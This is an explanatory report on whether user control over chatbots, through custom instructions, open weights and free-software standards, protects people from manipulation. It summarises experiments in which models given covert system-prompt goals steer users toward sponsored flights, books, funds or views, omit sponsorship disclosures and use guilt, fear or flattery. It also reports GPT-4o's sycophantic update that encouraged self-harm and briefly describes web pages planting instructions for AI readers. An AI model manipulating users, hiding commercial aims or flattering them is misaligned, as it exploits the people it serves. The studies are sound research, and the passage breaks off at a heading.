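# Does user control over AI models protect people from manipulation?

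## Manipulation, autonomy and the points at which a chatbot can be steered

User control over an AI model means that a chatbot's users, and not only the companies that build and sell it, can decide how it behaves. A user might write standing instructions for a commercial chatbot, download and retrain a model, or test a model for hidden behaviour. One common defence of these powers is that they protect people from manipulation, because a company can give a chatbot aims its customers would object to, and customers who can change the settings can remove those aims.

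*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading AI systems, so many people have a stake in whether user control protects against manipulation. Developers also endorse user control, within limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes the aim of maximising "users' autonomy and ability to use and customize the tool" as far as safety and feasibility allow.

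### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, often by hiding its aim. Rational persuasion offers reasons that the person can weigh and reject. For example, a chatbot uses rational persuasion when it tells a saver that one fund charges 0.2% a year and another 1.5%. Falsely telling her that the cheaper fund closes to new investment tonight would be manipulation, even if that fund is the better buy.

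Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. They disagree about whether it has to be hidden and whether anyone has to intend it, and both questions matter for chatbots.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, answer yes to both. They define manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly steers another person's decision by exploiting a weak point in how that person decides. "Covertly" means that the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The definition includes lying but excludes coercion, since a person under threat knows about the threat. It plausibly also covers a cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level to get people to eat more of it, but it does not cover a nutrition label.

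The hidden-influence view fits chatbots well, because the user sees a friendly reply but not the instruction behind it. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists everyday cases that fit the view badly, such as nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, since the targets usually notice what is going on. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed. That might explain guilt trips, but it doesn't explain a teenager nagging for a new phone, who isn't trying to hide the pressure or the motive.

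In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle described manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief ought to be true, attention ought to go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion ought to suit the situation. Nagging was hard to fit into this account, because a nagged parent need not believe or feel anything inappropriate. Noggle's "Mistake Account" of 2025 therefore adds another kind of mistake, the akratic choice, in which people act against their own better judgment. A parent who knows the old phone is fine but buys the new one to get some peace makes this mistake. Whether all manipulative pressure works this way is still an open question.

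The choice between these accounts affects what user control could achieve. If manipulation has to be hidden, showing users the instructions behind a chatbot would more or less end it. On Noggle's account it might not, because a user can read an instruction to play on her guilt, recognise the tactic when the chatbot uses it, and still feel guilty.

On whether manipulation requires intention, the encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out notifications and page designs and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention. It could easily end up using tricks that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would say that manipulation needs no intention, others that the algorithm does not really manipulate. Michael Klenk takes a middle position, defining manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer disregards whether the method reveals any reasons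 to the target. A developer who never checked how its system holds attention could be guilty of that. The definition at the head of this section requires neither secrecy nor intention. It is based on how the influence works on the person, because a developer's good intentions do not help a user whose reasoning has been exploited.

### Autonomy, and two ways to depend on a chatbot

Autonomy is a person's capacity to form beliefs and make choices by their own reasoning and for reasons they would endorse. Susser and colleagues split it into two conditions that are standard in the philosophical literature. Competency is the ability to think a choice through and act on the result. Authenticity means that the person would, on reflection, accept the values and goals behind the choice as their own. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation damages both, even when it leaves the target healthier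 or richer.

A published reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulative technology takes away people's autonomy has to show it by experiment. That seems right as a point about evidence. An experiment in which a chatbot changes someone's mind about a pension fund measures one belief on one occasion, but it doesn't show much about whether that person has become worse at making decisions.

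That kind of longer-lasting damage is closer to what people worry about when they talk about dependence on AI. The term covers two separate problems. Provider dependence is reliance on a company that can change, price or withdraw the model one uses. It affects a small firm that has built its customer service around one model, and a person whose favourite chatbot has a different manner after an update. Personal dependence is reliance on a model for judgment or emotional support in a way that weakens one's own capacities or relationships.

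Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, give an example of how a company might cultivate personal dependence. A user writes that they feel alone and have no one to talk to. A model with a hidden aim of increasing use offers itself as the one place to turn, and mentions that it knows the user is introverted. Running a copy of the model on the user's own computer would end their dependence on the company but would not relieve their loneliness. Their attachment might well deepen, because no company could switch the companion off.

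### The layers behind a reply

Three parties influence what a chatbot writes. The developer trains the model, the operator deploys it in a product, and the user talks to it. OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT, while a bank that builds an advice chatbot on an OpenAI model is only an operator.

Training comes first and sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Everything added later works through them. When a conversation starts, the product assembles a text for the model to read before it answers. The text begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator usually hides from the user. The user's custom instructions come next, along with any notes the product has saved from earlier chats, and then the user's message. If the model searches the web or opens a document, the product adds that text too.

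| Layer | Who writes it | What a user of a typical commercial chatbot can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Choose a different model |
| System prompt | Operator | Usually neither read nor change it |
| Custom instructions and memory | User; the product saves the memories | Read, edit or switch off |
| Message | User | Write it |
| Retrieved text | Anyone who publishes a page or sends a file | Switch search off, or check the source |

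These texts can contradict one another, so developers train models to rank them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" with OpenAI at the top, then the companies that build on its models, then users. This report calls those companies operators, though OpenAI calls them "developers". A few hard rules, such as the ban on helping to make bombs, apply regardless of what anyone instructs. Operators and users can change the defaults below those rules. Context can easily change the model's tone, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. Retrieved text comes last. In the version of the spec that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the order was platform, developer, user, guideline, untrusted text. A command buried in a web page should therefore carry no authority.

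In this order, the operator's instructions take priority over the user's custom instructions. If a user writes "never recommend products to me", a contrary system prompt can override the request, and the user may not find out. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT, but that promise does not cover the bank.

The ranking also depends on training. A model learns to put the operator's text above a stranger's, but nothing in the software forces it to, so it can make mistakes. OpenAI checks its models against the spec with 596 test prompts, and concedes that training can teach behaviour the spec rules out and can never cover every situation.

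### Four sources of manipulation

Suppose a woman with $10,000 in savings asks a chatbot where to put it. Manipulation could reach her from four directions.

The most obvious place to steer a chatbot is in the operator's instructions. Her bank runs the chatbot and uses the system prompt to steer savers towards its own funds, much like a sponsored recommendation. She can avoid this by switching to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. That removes the bank's instruction, but the weights still carry everything the developer's training put into them.

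That training may have biased the model towards exciting investments, because the people who rated its answers liked excitement. A custom instruction to list the drawbacks of every fund might correct this. But if she gives the bank's chatbot the same instruction, the system prompt still takes priority over it.

The third source is outsiders, such as a promoter who hides text in a web page instructing any AI that reads it to recommend a particular fund. Switching off web search keeps that text out but doesn't change the bank's prompt or the developer's training. If she has connected her downloaded copy to the web, it is no safer from such text than the bank's chatbot.

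Her own taste for agreement can also steer the model. She has already fallen for a fund and tells the model to stop hedging and back her up. An auditor could check the weights, the system prompt and the search results and find no evidence of anyone else's aims. She has used her control to ask for more sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when that is not warranted.

There is some evidence that models readily use flattery. Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios each with a simulated user, and had an AI judge score 15 manipulative tactics from 0 to 10. A form of sycophancy was one of only three tactics to average above 3. Flat denial of facts never occurred. The study gave each model a private objective and involved no human users, so the scores describe what models do under instruction, not how often real users encounter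 these tactics. Changing the system prompt, in either a benign or a malicious direction, strongly affected the tactics of DeepSeek-V3.2, the only model for which the paper reports that test.

### What happens when someone tells a model to manipulate

The largest of these experiments to measure effects on real people comes from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The questions covered public policy (should police use live facial recognition?), finance (how would you split a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one?) and health (which of two invented supplements do you prefer?).

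Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of information cards. The others talked for at least five exchanges with the model, whose system prompt gave it a covert goal of pushing one answer. In half of these conversations the prompt also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and in the other half it told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive. Afterwards participants gave their view again and chose whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or staking a small bonus.

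The cards were also one-sided, so the study compares a biased chatbot with biased reading material. It had no group that talked to an honest chatbot.

The table gives the share of people who switched to the promoted side, among those who started on the other side. The percentages come from the counts and odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues report.

| Topic | One-sided cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Chatbot with a covert goal and manipulative tactics |
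|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance, the odds of switching sides were 3.4 times as high with the manipulative chatbot as with the cards (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 4.5). They were 2.1 times as high in public policy and 1.4 times as high in health. Behaviour changed less than opinion. In finance, 62% staked their bonus after talking to the manipulative chatbot, compared with 52% after the cards. In health, neither chatbot detectably changed what people did.

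An AI judge then checked the public policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when the prompt asked for them, and in 8.8% when it did not. Yet the two chatbots were about equally persuasive on public policy, and in finance they differed on only one of four measures. The instruction to manipulate did make the model more effective in health. People were less likely to be persuaded when the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of information, but these correlations are loose. The judge also agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of examples chosen to be difficult.

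Still, the comparison between the two chatbots suggests that, outside health, most of the effect came from the covert goal that both pursued through conversation. Some of that effect may be ordinary persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that in finance the conversation helped people work through the details. But participants did not seem to suspect much. With either chatbot, those in the finance studies gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 to the statement that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves.

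Shen and colleagues studied 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, where some of the chatbots had hidden harmful or benign aims. They ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion on the conversations, and the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. A user on the lookout for guilt trips and false deadlines would therefore be watching for at most a small part of what changes people's beliefs.

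Both experiments put the aim in the model's instructions. They show what an operator could do, but they did not test the effects of training or of planted web pages.

### The argument for user control

The case for user control as a protection against manipulation can now be set out in four premises.

1. A chatbot serves a hidden aim only if someone other than the user controls part of what shapes its replies.
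2. Users who hold that control can find the hidden aim or remove it.
3. Users who can do this will do it.
4. What they choose in its place serves them.

If all four hold, giving users control protects them. Each can fail.

The DeepMind study gives the first premise some support. In a side experiment with simulated users, manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of replies when the prompt asked for them, 22.3% when it gave only a covert goal, and 1.9% when it told the model to help the user reach a decision. Removing the other party's aim removed most of the manipulation. But manipulation can also occur without serving anyone's purpose, as when training accidentally biases a model or a user asks for flattery.

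The second premise is stronger on removal than on discovery. A user who runs a model without the operator's system prompt removes every instruction in it, including those they didn't know about. But they can't remove a bias in the weights without finding it first. They can't find it by reading the weights, which are just numbers, and the detection results above suggest that it would be hard to spot from the conversation alone.

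Susser and colleagues doubt that telling people they are targets of manipulation is enough to protect them. To neutralise it, a person would have to understand who is behind it, what strategy they are using, and why. Someone who uses a chatbot to save time may not make that effort.

The fourth premise fails for the saver who wanted backing for her favourite fund. Better and easier tools would help with the other failures, in which users cannot find a hidden aim or cannot be bothered to look for one. But when the problem is what users choose, better tools will give them more of it.

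## Why having a model's weights is not the same as controlling it

Suppose the saver with $10,000 gives up on her bank's chatbot and downloads an open-weight model to her laptop. The bank's instructions are gone, but she doesn't yet have much control over what the model tells her about funds.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between releasing a model and giving people access to it. A developer releases a model by publishing its parts. People have access only if they also have the hardware, software and knowledge to use those parts. Control takes more than access, because the saver could run her model every day without learning which funds it tends to favour or why.

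### What a weights file contains

A weights file holds billions of numbers, known as parameters, arranged in grids. To answer a question, software converts the text into numbers, combines them with each grid in turn by multiplying and adding, and turns the result into a guess at the next word or piece of a word. It adds the guess to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete.

If a bank wrote an ordinary program that favoured the bank's funds, the code would contain a line such as "if the customer is undecided, show the house fund first". A programmer with the code could find that line and delete it. A model with the same bias has no such line, because the bias is spread across a great many numbers, none of which means much on its own.

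Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, draws a related contrast for ordinary programs in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*. Programmers write source code, which anyone who knows programming can read and change. Users of commercial software usually get only the executable, "a series of numbers" that a computer runs efficiently but people find extremely hard to understand.

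A weights file resembles an executable, except that a company selling an executable has the source code, while a model's developer has no readable version either. In their 2025 slides, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, Kooyman and Siewicz state that the parts of a machine-learning system that are not software have no equivalent of source code. The activist Jason Self goes further in *Your digital life isn't yours* (2025), writing that even the people who made such systems often cannot explain their logic.

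People can still change weights that they can't read. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, adjusts the numbers automatically. A programmer has to understand at least part of a program to change it, but someone can fine-tune a model without understanding how it worked before or how it works now. Testing the result is therefore more important than with ordinary software.

### What a download allows and what it leaves out

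A local copy gives the saver three things that her bank's chatbot did not. Her questions stay on her machine as long as she doesn't connect the model to the web. The model also stays the same unless she changes it, because nobody else can update it. And she can modify it however she likes, including by removing the developer's filters.

The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) divides a model into training data, weights, and the code that prepared the data and ran the training. An open-weight release gives her only the weights. If the model keeps steering her towards risky funds, she can't search the training data for the cause, remove it, and repeat the training.

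She may also lack hardware and skill. Solaiman and colleagues list the costs of setting up and maintaining a model as well as the price of the machine. Free programs with a chat window have made small models fairly easy to run, but working out whether a model is biased takes much more skill than running it.

The licence can also limit her. Some developers publish models under "Responsible AI" licences, which forbid uses such as surveillance and crime prediction. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the foundation's complaint that these licences don't require developers to supply what users need for control, such as the complete training inputs and settings.

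### Four tests of control

Meaningful control over a model involves four abilities, and each can serve as a test.

- **See:** can the user find out what shapes the model's behaviour?
- **Change:** can the user alter it?
- **Check:** can the user tell whether the change worked, and whether it had side effects?
- **Keep or leave:** can the user go on using the result if the provider changes its mind, or take it elsewhere?

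The table applies them to five common arrangements. In the second, a customer pays to send text to a company's model through a programming interface and writes the system prompt. In the third, the customer also uploads examples, which the company uses to fine-tune a private version of the model on its own servers.

| Arrangement | See | Change | Check | Keep or leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with custom instructions | Own instructions, but usually not the operator's | Style and some defaults, unless the operator overrides them | By trying questions | Can copy the instructions, but not the model |
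| Programming interface, customer writes the system prompt | The system prompt, but not the training or any rules the company adds | Everything in the prompt | By running the same questions with different prompts | Can reuse the prompt with another model; loses this one if the company retires it |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The prompt and the new examples | Learned behaviour, within the company's rules | By comparing answers before and after | Keeps the examples, but usually not the new weights |
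| Downloaded weights | The prompt and the weights, but not what produced them | The prompt, weights and surrounding software | By trying questions and by examining the internals | Keeps a working copy for as long as the hardware lasts |
| Weights with training data and code | All of the above, plus the data and training method | Everything, including training again from scratch | As above, and by tracing behaviour back to the data | Same as for downloaded weights |

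Customers who write the system prompt gain a lot over ordinary chatbot users, because they become the operator. If the saver paid for this kind of access, the model would no longer have the bank's prompt and she wouldn't need special hardware, but she would still depend on the company that runs the model.

Downloading a model helps most with the last test and much less with the first, because the person who saved it can open the weights but can't understand them. Releasing the data and code helps more, at least for researchers. The Open Source Initiative gives the example of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to its training data and watched how the model memorised or forgot it. To do this, they needed the full dataset and saved copies of the model from different points in training.

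Some people want to limit the ability to keep a model. In September 2026, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered a study of emergency shut-off switches for the most advanced models. Hall (2026), in *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches*, reports that Greg Farough of the Free Software Foundation objected to leaving such a switch with the companies, though not to the switch itself, and did not trust even a well-meaning independent body to verify it. Hall takes him to mean that only the person using the software should be able to switch it off.

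However, a developer that cannot withdraw a model cannot repair it either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, because people already had copies. If OpenAI had released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o for download, users who enjoyed the flattery could have kept it.

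### The four freedoms and the dispute over training data

Supporters of free software worked out an account of user control decades before chatbots. In their usage, "free" refers to liberty and not to price. Stallman numbers the four freedoms that a program's users should have from zero:

- **Freedom 0:** to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- **Freedom 1:** to study the source code and change it.
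- **Freedom 2:** to make and share exact copies.
- **Freedom 3:** to share their modified versions.

The first two freedoms give each user individual control, and the other two, which cover sharing, let a group of users exercise control together. Sharing matters to people who can't program, because someone else can make a change and pass it on.

It is unclear how freedom 1 applies to a model. Software's source code is usually defined as the form a programmer would prefer to modify. People who adapt a model normally start from its weights, which suggests that the weights are the source. But someone who wants to study why the model behaves as it does, or build it differently, would want the training data. FOSDEM's *Panel: When is an AI system free/open?*, a discussion at a free software conference in 2025, listed whether weights can be source code among its topics. Two of the movement's main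 organisations have taken different positions on training data.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, developers must release the weights, the training code, and either the training data or an account of it detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

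The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman founded in 1985, wants users to have the training data itself. FOSS Force, a news site that covers free software, quotes its position that a machine-learning application isn't free "unless all its training data and the related scripts" respect users' freedoms. The FSF accepts that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold some data, such as medical records, but it would still call the result nonfree, though using it might be excusable. In such cases, according to FOSS Force (2025), the FSF requires that the software parts be free and that users get the application in a form that reasonably supports further training, retraining from scratch, or both.

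| Question | Open Source Initiative | Free Software Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer release the code and weights? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the developer release the training data? | No, a detailed description is enough | Yes, for the application to count as free |
| What if the data is private? | The model can still qualify | The application is nonfree, but using it may be justifiable |
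| Status in December 2026 | Version 1.0, with discussions about its future | Criteria still in progress |

The best practical argument for the Open Source Initiative's position is that developers often can't publish their data. A hospital can't post its patients' records, and copyright law may let a developer train on a web page but not republish it. If the definition required all the data, it would exclude models whose developers were as open as the law allowed.

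Critics reply that a description of the data doesn't let anyone verify the model. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a forum post about a draft of the definition, disputes a comparison between training data and the closed system libraries that a free program may rely on. A user can verify what the text editor Emacs does even when it runs on Apple's closed operating system, but training data directly shapes what a model produces. Another post, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, adds that much of the work on a model goes into collecting and selecting data, so outsiders without the data can't contribute on equal terms.

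For protection against manipulation, the critics have the better argument. A developer who added examples to favour a particular fund could leave them out of its description of the training data. Publishing the dataset would give outsiders a chance to find them, but outsiders would still have to trust that the developer had used that dataset, or pay to repeat the training. Publishing the data also wouldn't remove an unintended bias, such as one that came from raters who liked exciting answers.

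Neither organisation has finished its work. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future, and the organisation still listed version 1.0 on its website in December 2026. The Free Software Foundation announced its project in the autumn of 2024. That November, its monthly newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024), ran an item headed "OSAID erodes the meaning of 'open source'" (OSAID is the acronym for the rival definition).

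Kooyman and Siewicz, both on the staff of the Free Software Foundation (FSF), told the 2025 conference that the criteria for machine learning had no deadline. In their slides, they left open whether it is morally justifiable to use an application whose training data is unavailable. The December issue of the FSF's *Free Software Supporter* (2026) has items on refrigerators, school software and Android, but no finished criteria for machine learning.

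### How large a model an ordinary computer can run

A user who wants to run a model has to fit its weights into memory. The calculation is simple:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often publish weights at 16 or 8 bits per parameter, and users can compress them by rounding each number more coarsely. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts each parameter from 2 bytes to half a byte, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs 4 gigabytes. The compression can make the model's answers worse.

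Running the model takes around 20% more memory than this, according to Solaiman and colleagues, and very long conversations need more. The last column shows roughly what machine is required.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | At 4 bits, with 20% extra | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | about 5 GB | A fairly recent laptop |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 42 GB | A high-memory desktop, or one data-centre processor |
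| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 600 GB | A server with eight 80 GB processors |

Many people own a laptop that could run the smallest of these models, though cheap and older ones would run it poorly. The 70-billion-parameter model is too big for a typical gaming PC, whose graphics card has well under 42 gigabytes of memory. The people who can run it at home are mostly enthusiasts and professionals with expensive machines. Nearly no one except companies, universities and hosting services can run the trillion-parameter model. Solaiman and colleagues put the early 2025 price of an Nvidia H100, a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, at about $25,000. Eight would have cost about $200,000, not including the rest of the server.

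Changing a large model takes even more memory than loading it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, needs 405 gigabytes to load at 8 bits per parameter but 3,250 gigabytes for full fine-tuning. Methods that need less memory adjust only a small part of a model, though they can work less well.

The number of people who run models locally is hard to estimate because downloaded copies don't send usage data to anyone. Casper and colleagues describe the use of open-weight models as difficult to track, but they report that gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. One company can download a model many times, so this isn't a count of people. A model of that size takes about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so many of the downloads probably went to servers. Even if every download were by a different person at home,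 the total would be less than half a percent of the 700 million people who use leading AI systems every week.

The lack of good models to download is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, but more recent comparisons show a smaller gap. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October.

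These figures compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, but the best models are often too large to run at home. Solaiman and colleagues compared leading models in early 2025, and the two open-weight ones, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3, each needed at least eight data-centre processors. The saver's laptop can run only a much smaller model, which will usually know less about pensions, tax and fund charges, so she might avoid her bank's sales pitch but get worse advice.

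### Open weights on someone else's server

Many people who can't run a large open-weight model use one through a website or app instead. Solaiman and colleagues list the hosting options. With local hosting, the model runs on the user's own hardware. Self-hosting can also mean renting a machine from a cloud company and running the model there. With managed hosting, another organisation runs the model and the customer only sends text to the model.

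For light use, managed hosting is far cheaper than running a model locally. DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million tokens (pieces of words) of DeepSeek v3's output, while the processors to run it locally cost at least $256,000. Someone who wanted a million tokens a month, several novels' worth of text, would pay about $13 a year, plus a smaller charge for the text sent in.

But the host is now the operator, so it can add a hidden system prompt, filter the replies or fine-tune the model before offering it. Solaiman and colleagues warn that an interface can conceal such layers from the user. If the saver's bank replaced its commercial model with an open-weight one, the bank could keep the instruction to promote its own funds, and the saver would see the same chat window.

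Stallman objected to this kind of arrangement before chatbots became popular. He calls it "Service as a Software Substitute", and his example is a translation website. Whoever runs the server controls the translation of a user's text, even if every program on the server is free software.

Open weights still help the customer of a hosting company. If several companies offer the same model, she can switch between them without getting used to a new model. Someone with the right hardware can also run the original weights and compare the answers with the host's. A persistent difference could point to a hidden prompt, though heavy compression could also cause it. Neither is possible if an app doesn't disclose which model it uses.

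### When a provider withdraws a model

Dependence on a provider is easy to overlook until the company changes its terms. *The real-life risks of relying on proprietary software* (Kooyman, 2026) describes how Microsoft removed email from the free version of its software for schools. Schools that had given up their own systems faced higher bills or a difficult move. A chatbot can be harder to replace, because another model may behave differently even with the same instructions.

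OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users complained that they had lost a model whose manner they liked, and some described it as losing a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, but removed it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. Users had no copy of the model because OpenAI never published the weights. They could save their old conversations and paste them into another model, but that model might well answer in a different manner.

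A local copy would have solved this problem for anyone with the hardware to run it. But it would have preserved GPT-4o's faults and done nothing about personal dependence.

Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Its users risked losing their companions and had reason to worry about who would get their conversations. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said that the service would continue and that the buyer would get user data, except for the data and accounts of under-18s.

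So the adults may well keep their companions, but under an owner they didn't choose. That owner will be able to change the companions' instructions and will have records of what users said when they were lonely or upset. Those records would help anyone who wanted to manipulate the users.

If those users had run their companions on their own computers, their conversations would not have been among the assets for sale, and no buyer could have changed the companions' instructions. But the users would have had to save more than the weights, because a companion's personality also depends on the text that describes the character and on earlier chats. A 15-year-old with a local copy could have kept the companion too, and neither the company nor a court could have imposed an age limit on it.

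## Instructions: what operators can hide in them and what users can undo

Most people use a model that a company has set up, and one sentence in the company's system prompt can change what the model recommends.

### How a hidden sentence sells a dearer ticket

A traveller asks the chatbot on a flight-booking website for a ticket from New York to Mumbai. The website has two, with similar schedules. One costs between $500 and $699. The other costs between $1,200 and $1,500, and the airline selling it sponsors the website. The system prompt, which the traveller can't see, includes an instruction to give priority to the website's sponsors.

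Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, ran this test on 23 models with simulated travellers. The sponsored ticket always cost at least 1.7 times as much as the other one, and usually more than twice as much. Still, 18 of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. These models were new in late 2025, and their developers have since released others.

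The instruction had three versions, all mild enough to leave the model free to suggest the cheaper ticket. One was to "prioritize displaying flights" from the sponsors, another was to try to guide customers towards them, and the third mentioned company guidelines that recommended favouring them. The wording made no significant difference, but the choice of model did, presumably because developers train their models differently. That doesn't help the traveller much, since she may not know which model the website uses.

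Her apparent wealth mattered too. Wu and colleagues gave each traveller a background, such as working as a neurosurgeon or working long hours in a warehouse. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to the better-off travellers 64% of the time and to the others 49% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, and found a stronger effect when the customer's wealth was stated outright. Raising it from $500 to $200,000 changed how often GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored option by almost 80 percentage points. Raising the website's commission from 1% to 20% of the ticket price changed it by at most 7 points.

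The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because an AI judge classified what each reply recommended. In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues found sponsored recommendations in only 4.7% of trials, because the judge often ran out of space before giving a verdict. After they fixed this, three different judges produced rates of 47%, 65% and 71% for the same 1,000 replies. All three rates are high, but small differences between models may not mean much.

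In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, the traveller named the cheaper airline and asked to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative anyway in 88% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so a traveller who checked the facts would have found nothing wrong. But when models raised the sponsored flight, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, the most restrained of the leading models in the first test, left it out almost every time. (This figure depends heavily on the judge. Maier and colleagues' three judges found such omissions in 5%, 33% and 34% of the same set of replies.)

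### What people do when a chatbot is selling

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

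Each participant used one of five shopping tools. At the end, the researchers asked whether the tool had favoured any products and, if so, which. The table's last column gives the share of the books people named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| Shopping tool | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that moved sponsored books up the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
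| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same persuasive chatbot, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, but a system prompt telling the chatbot to persuade led to a sharp increase. Only 22.3% of that chatbot's users said they had noticed any bias, and the figure fell to 14.6% when the chatbot was also told to hide its intent.

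When the chatbot hid its intent, it toned down its pitch and fewer people chose a sponsored book. They still chose one at nearly twice the rate of people using the search page. An operator that cares more about its reputation than about short-term sales might well prefer the toned-down version.

The five models in the experiment, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded. Claude apparently didn't show the restraint it had shown in the flight test when a prompt explicitly told it to sell.

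The chatbot did much of its selling by neglecting the books that weren't sponsored. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and it tended to describe the others flatly or attach caveats to them. Conversations with more of these caveats were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, though this is only a correlation. The chatbot rarely made things up. To spot this steering, a reader would have to notice how little it had said about the other books.

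The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% with the labels was not statistically significant, and the data fit anything from no effect to a drop of about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants. The low score for identifying the promotion is hard to interpret too, because someone who had read the word "Sponsored" might not have thought of the chatbot as biased. Still, more than half of the people who were warned chose what the chatbot was selling, which fits the view that people can know about an influence and still give in to it.

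The study offers limited evidence on whether the persuasion left participants worse off. They could exchange their book for $1, and those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as everyone else. When the researchers then revealed which books they had promoted, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by about 1 point in the search group. But the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were as good as the rest on average, whereas a bank has more reason to promote the fund with the highest charges. The books also cost participants nothing, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up elsewhere, although a real shopper could.

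### How advertising in ChatGPT works now

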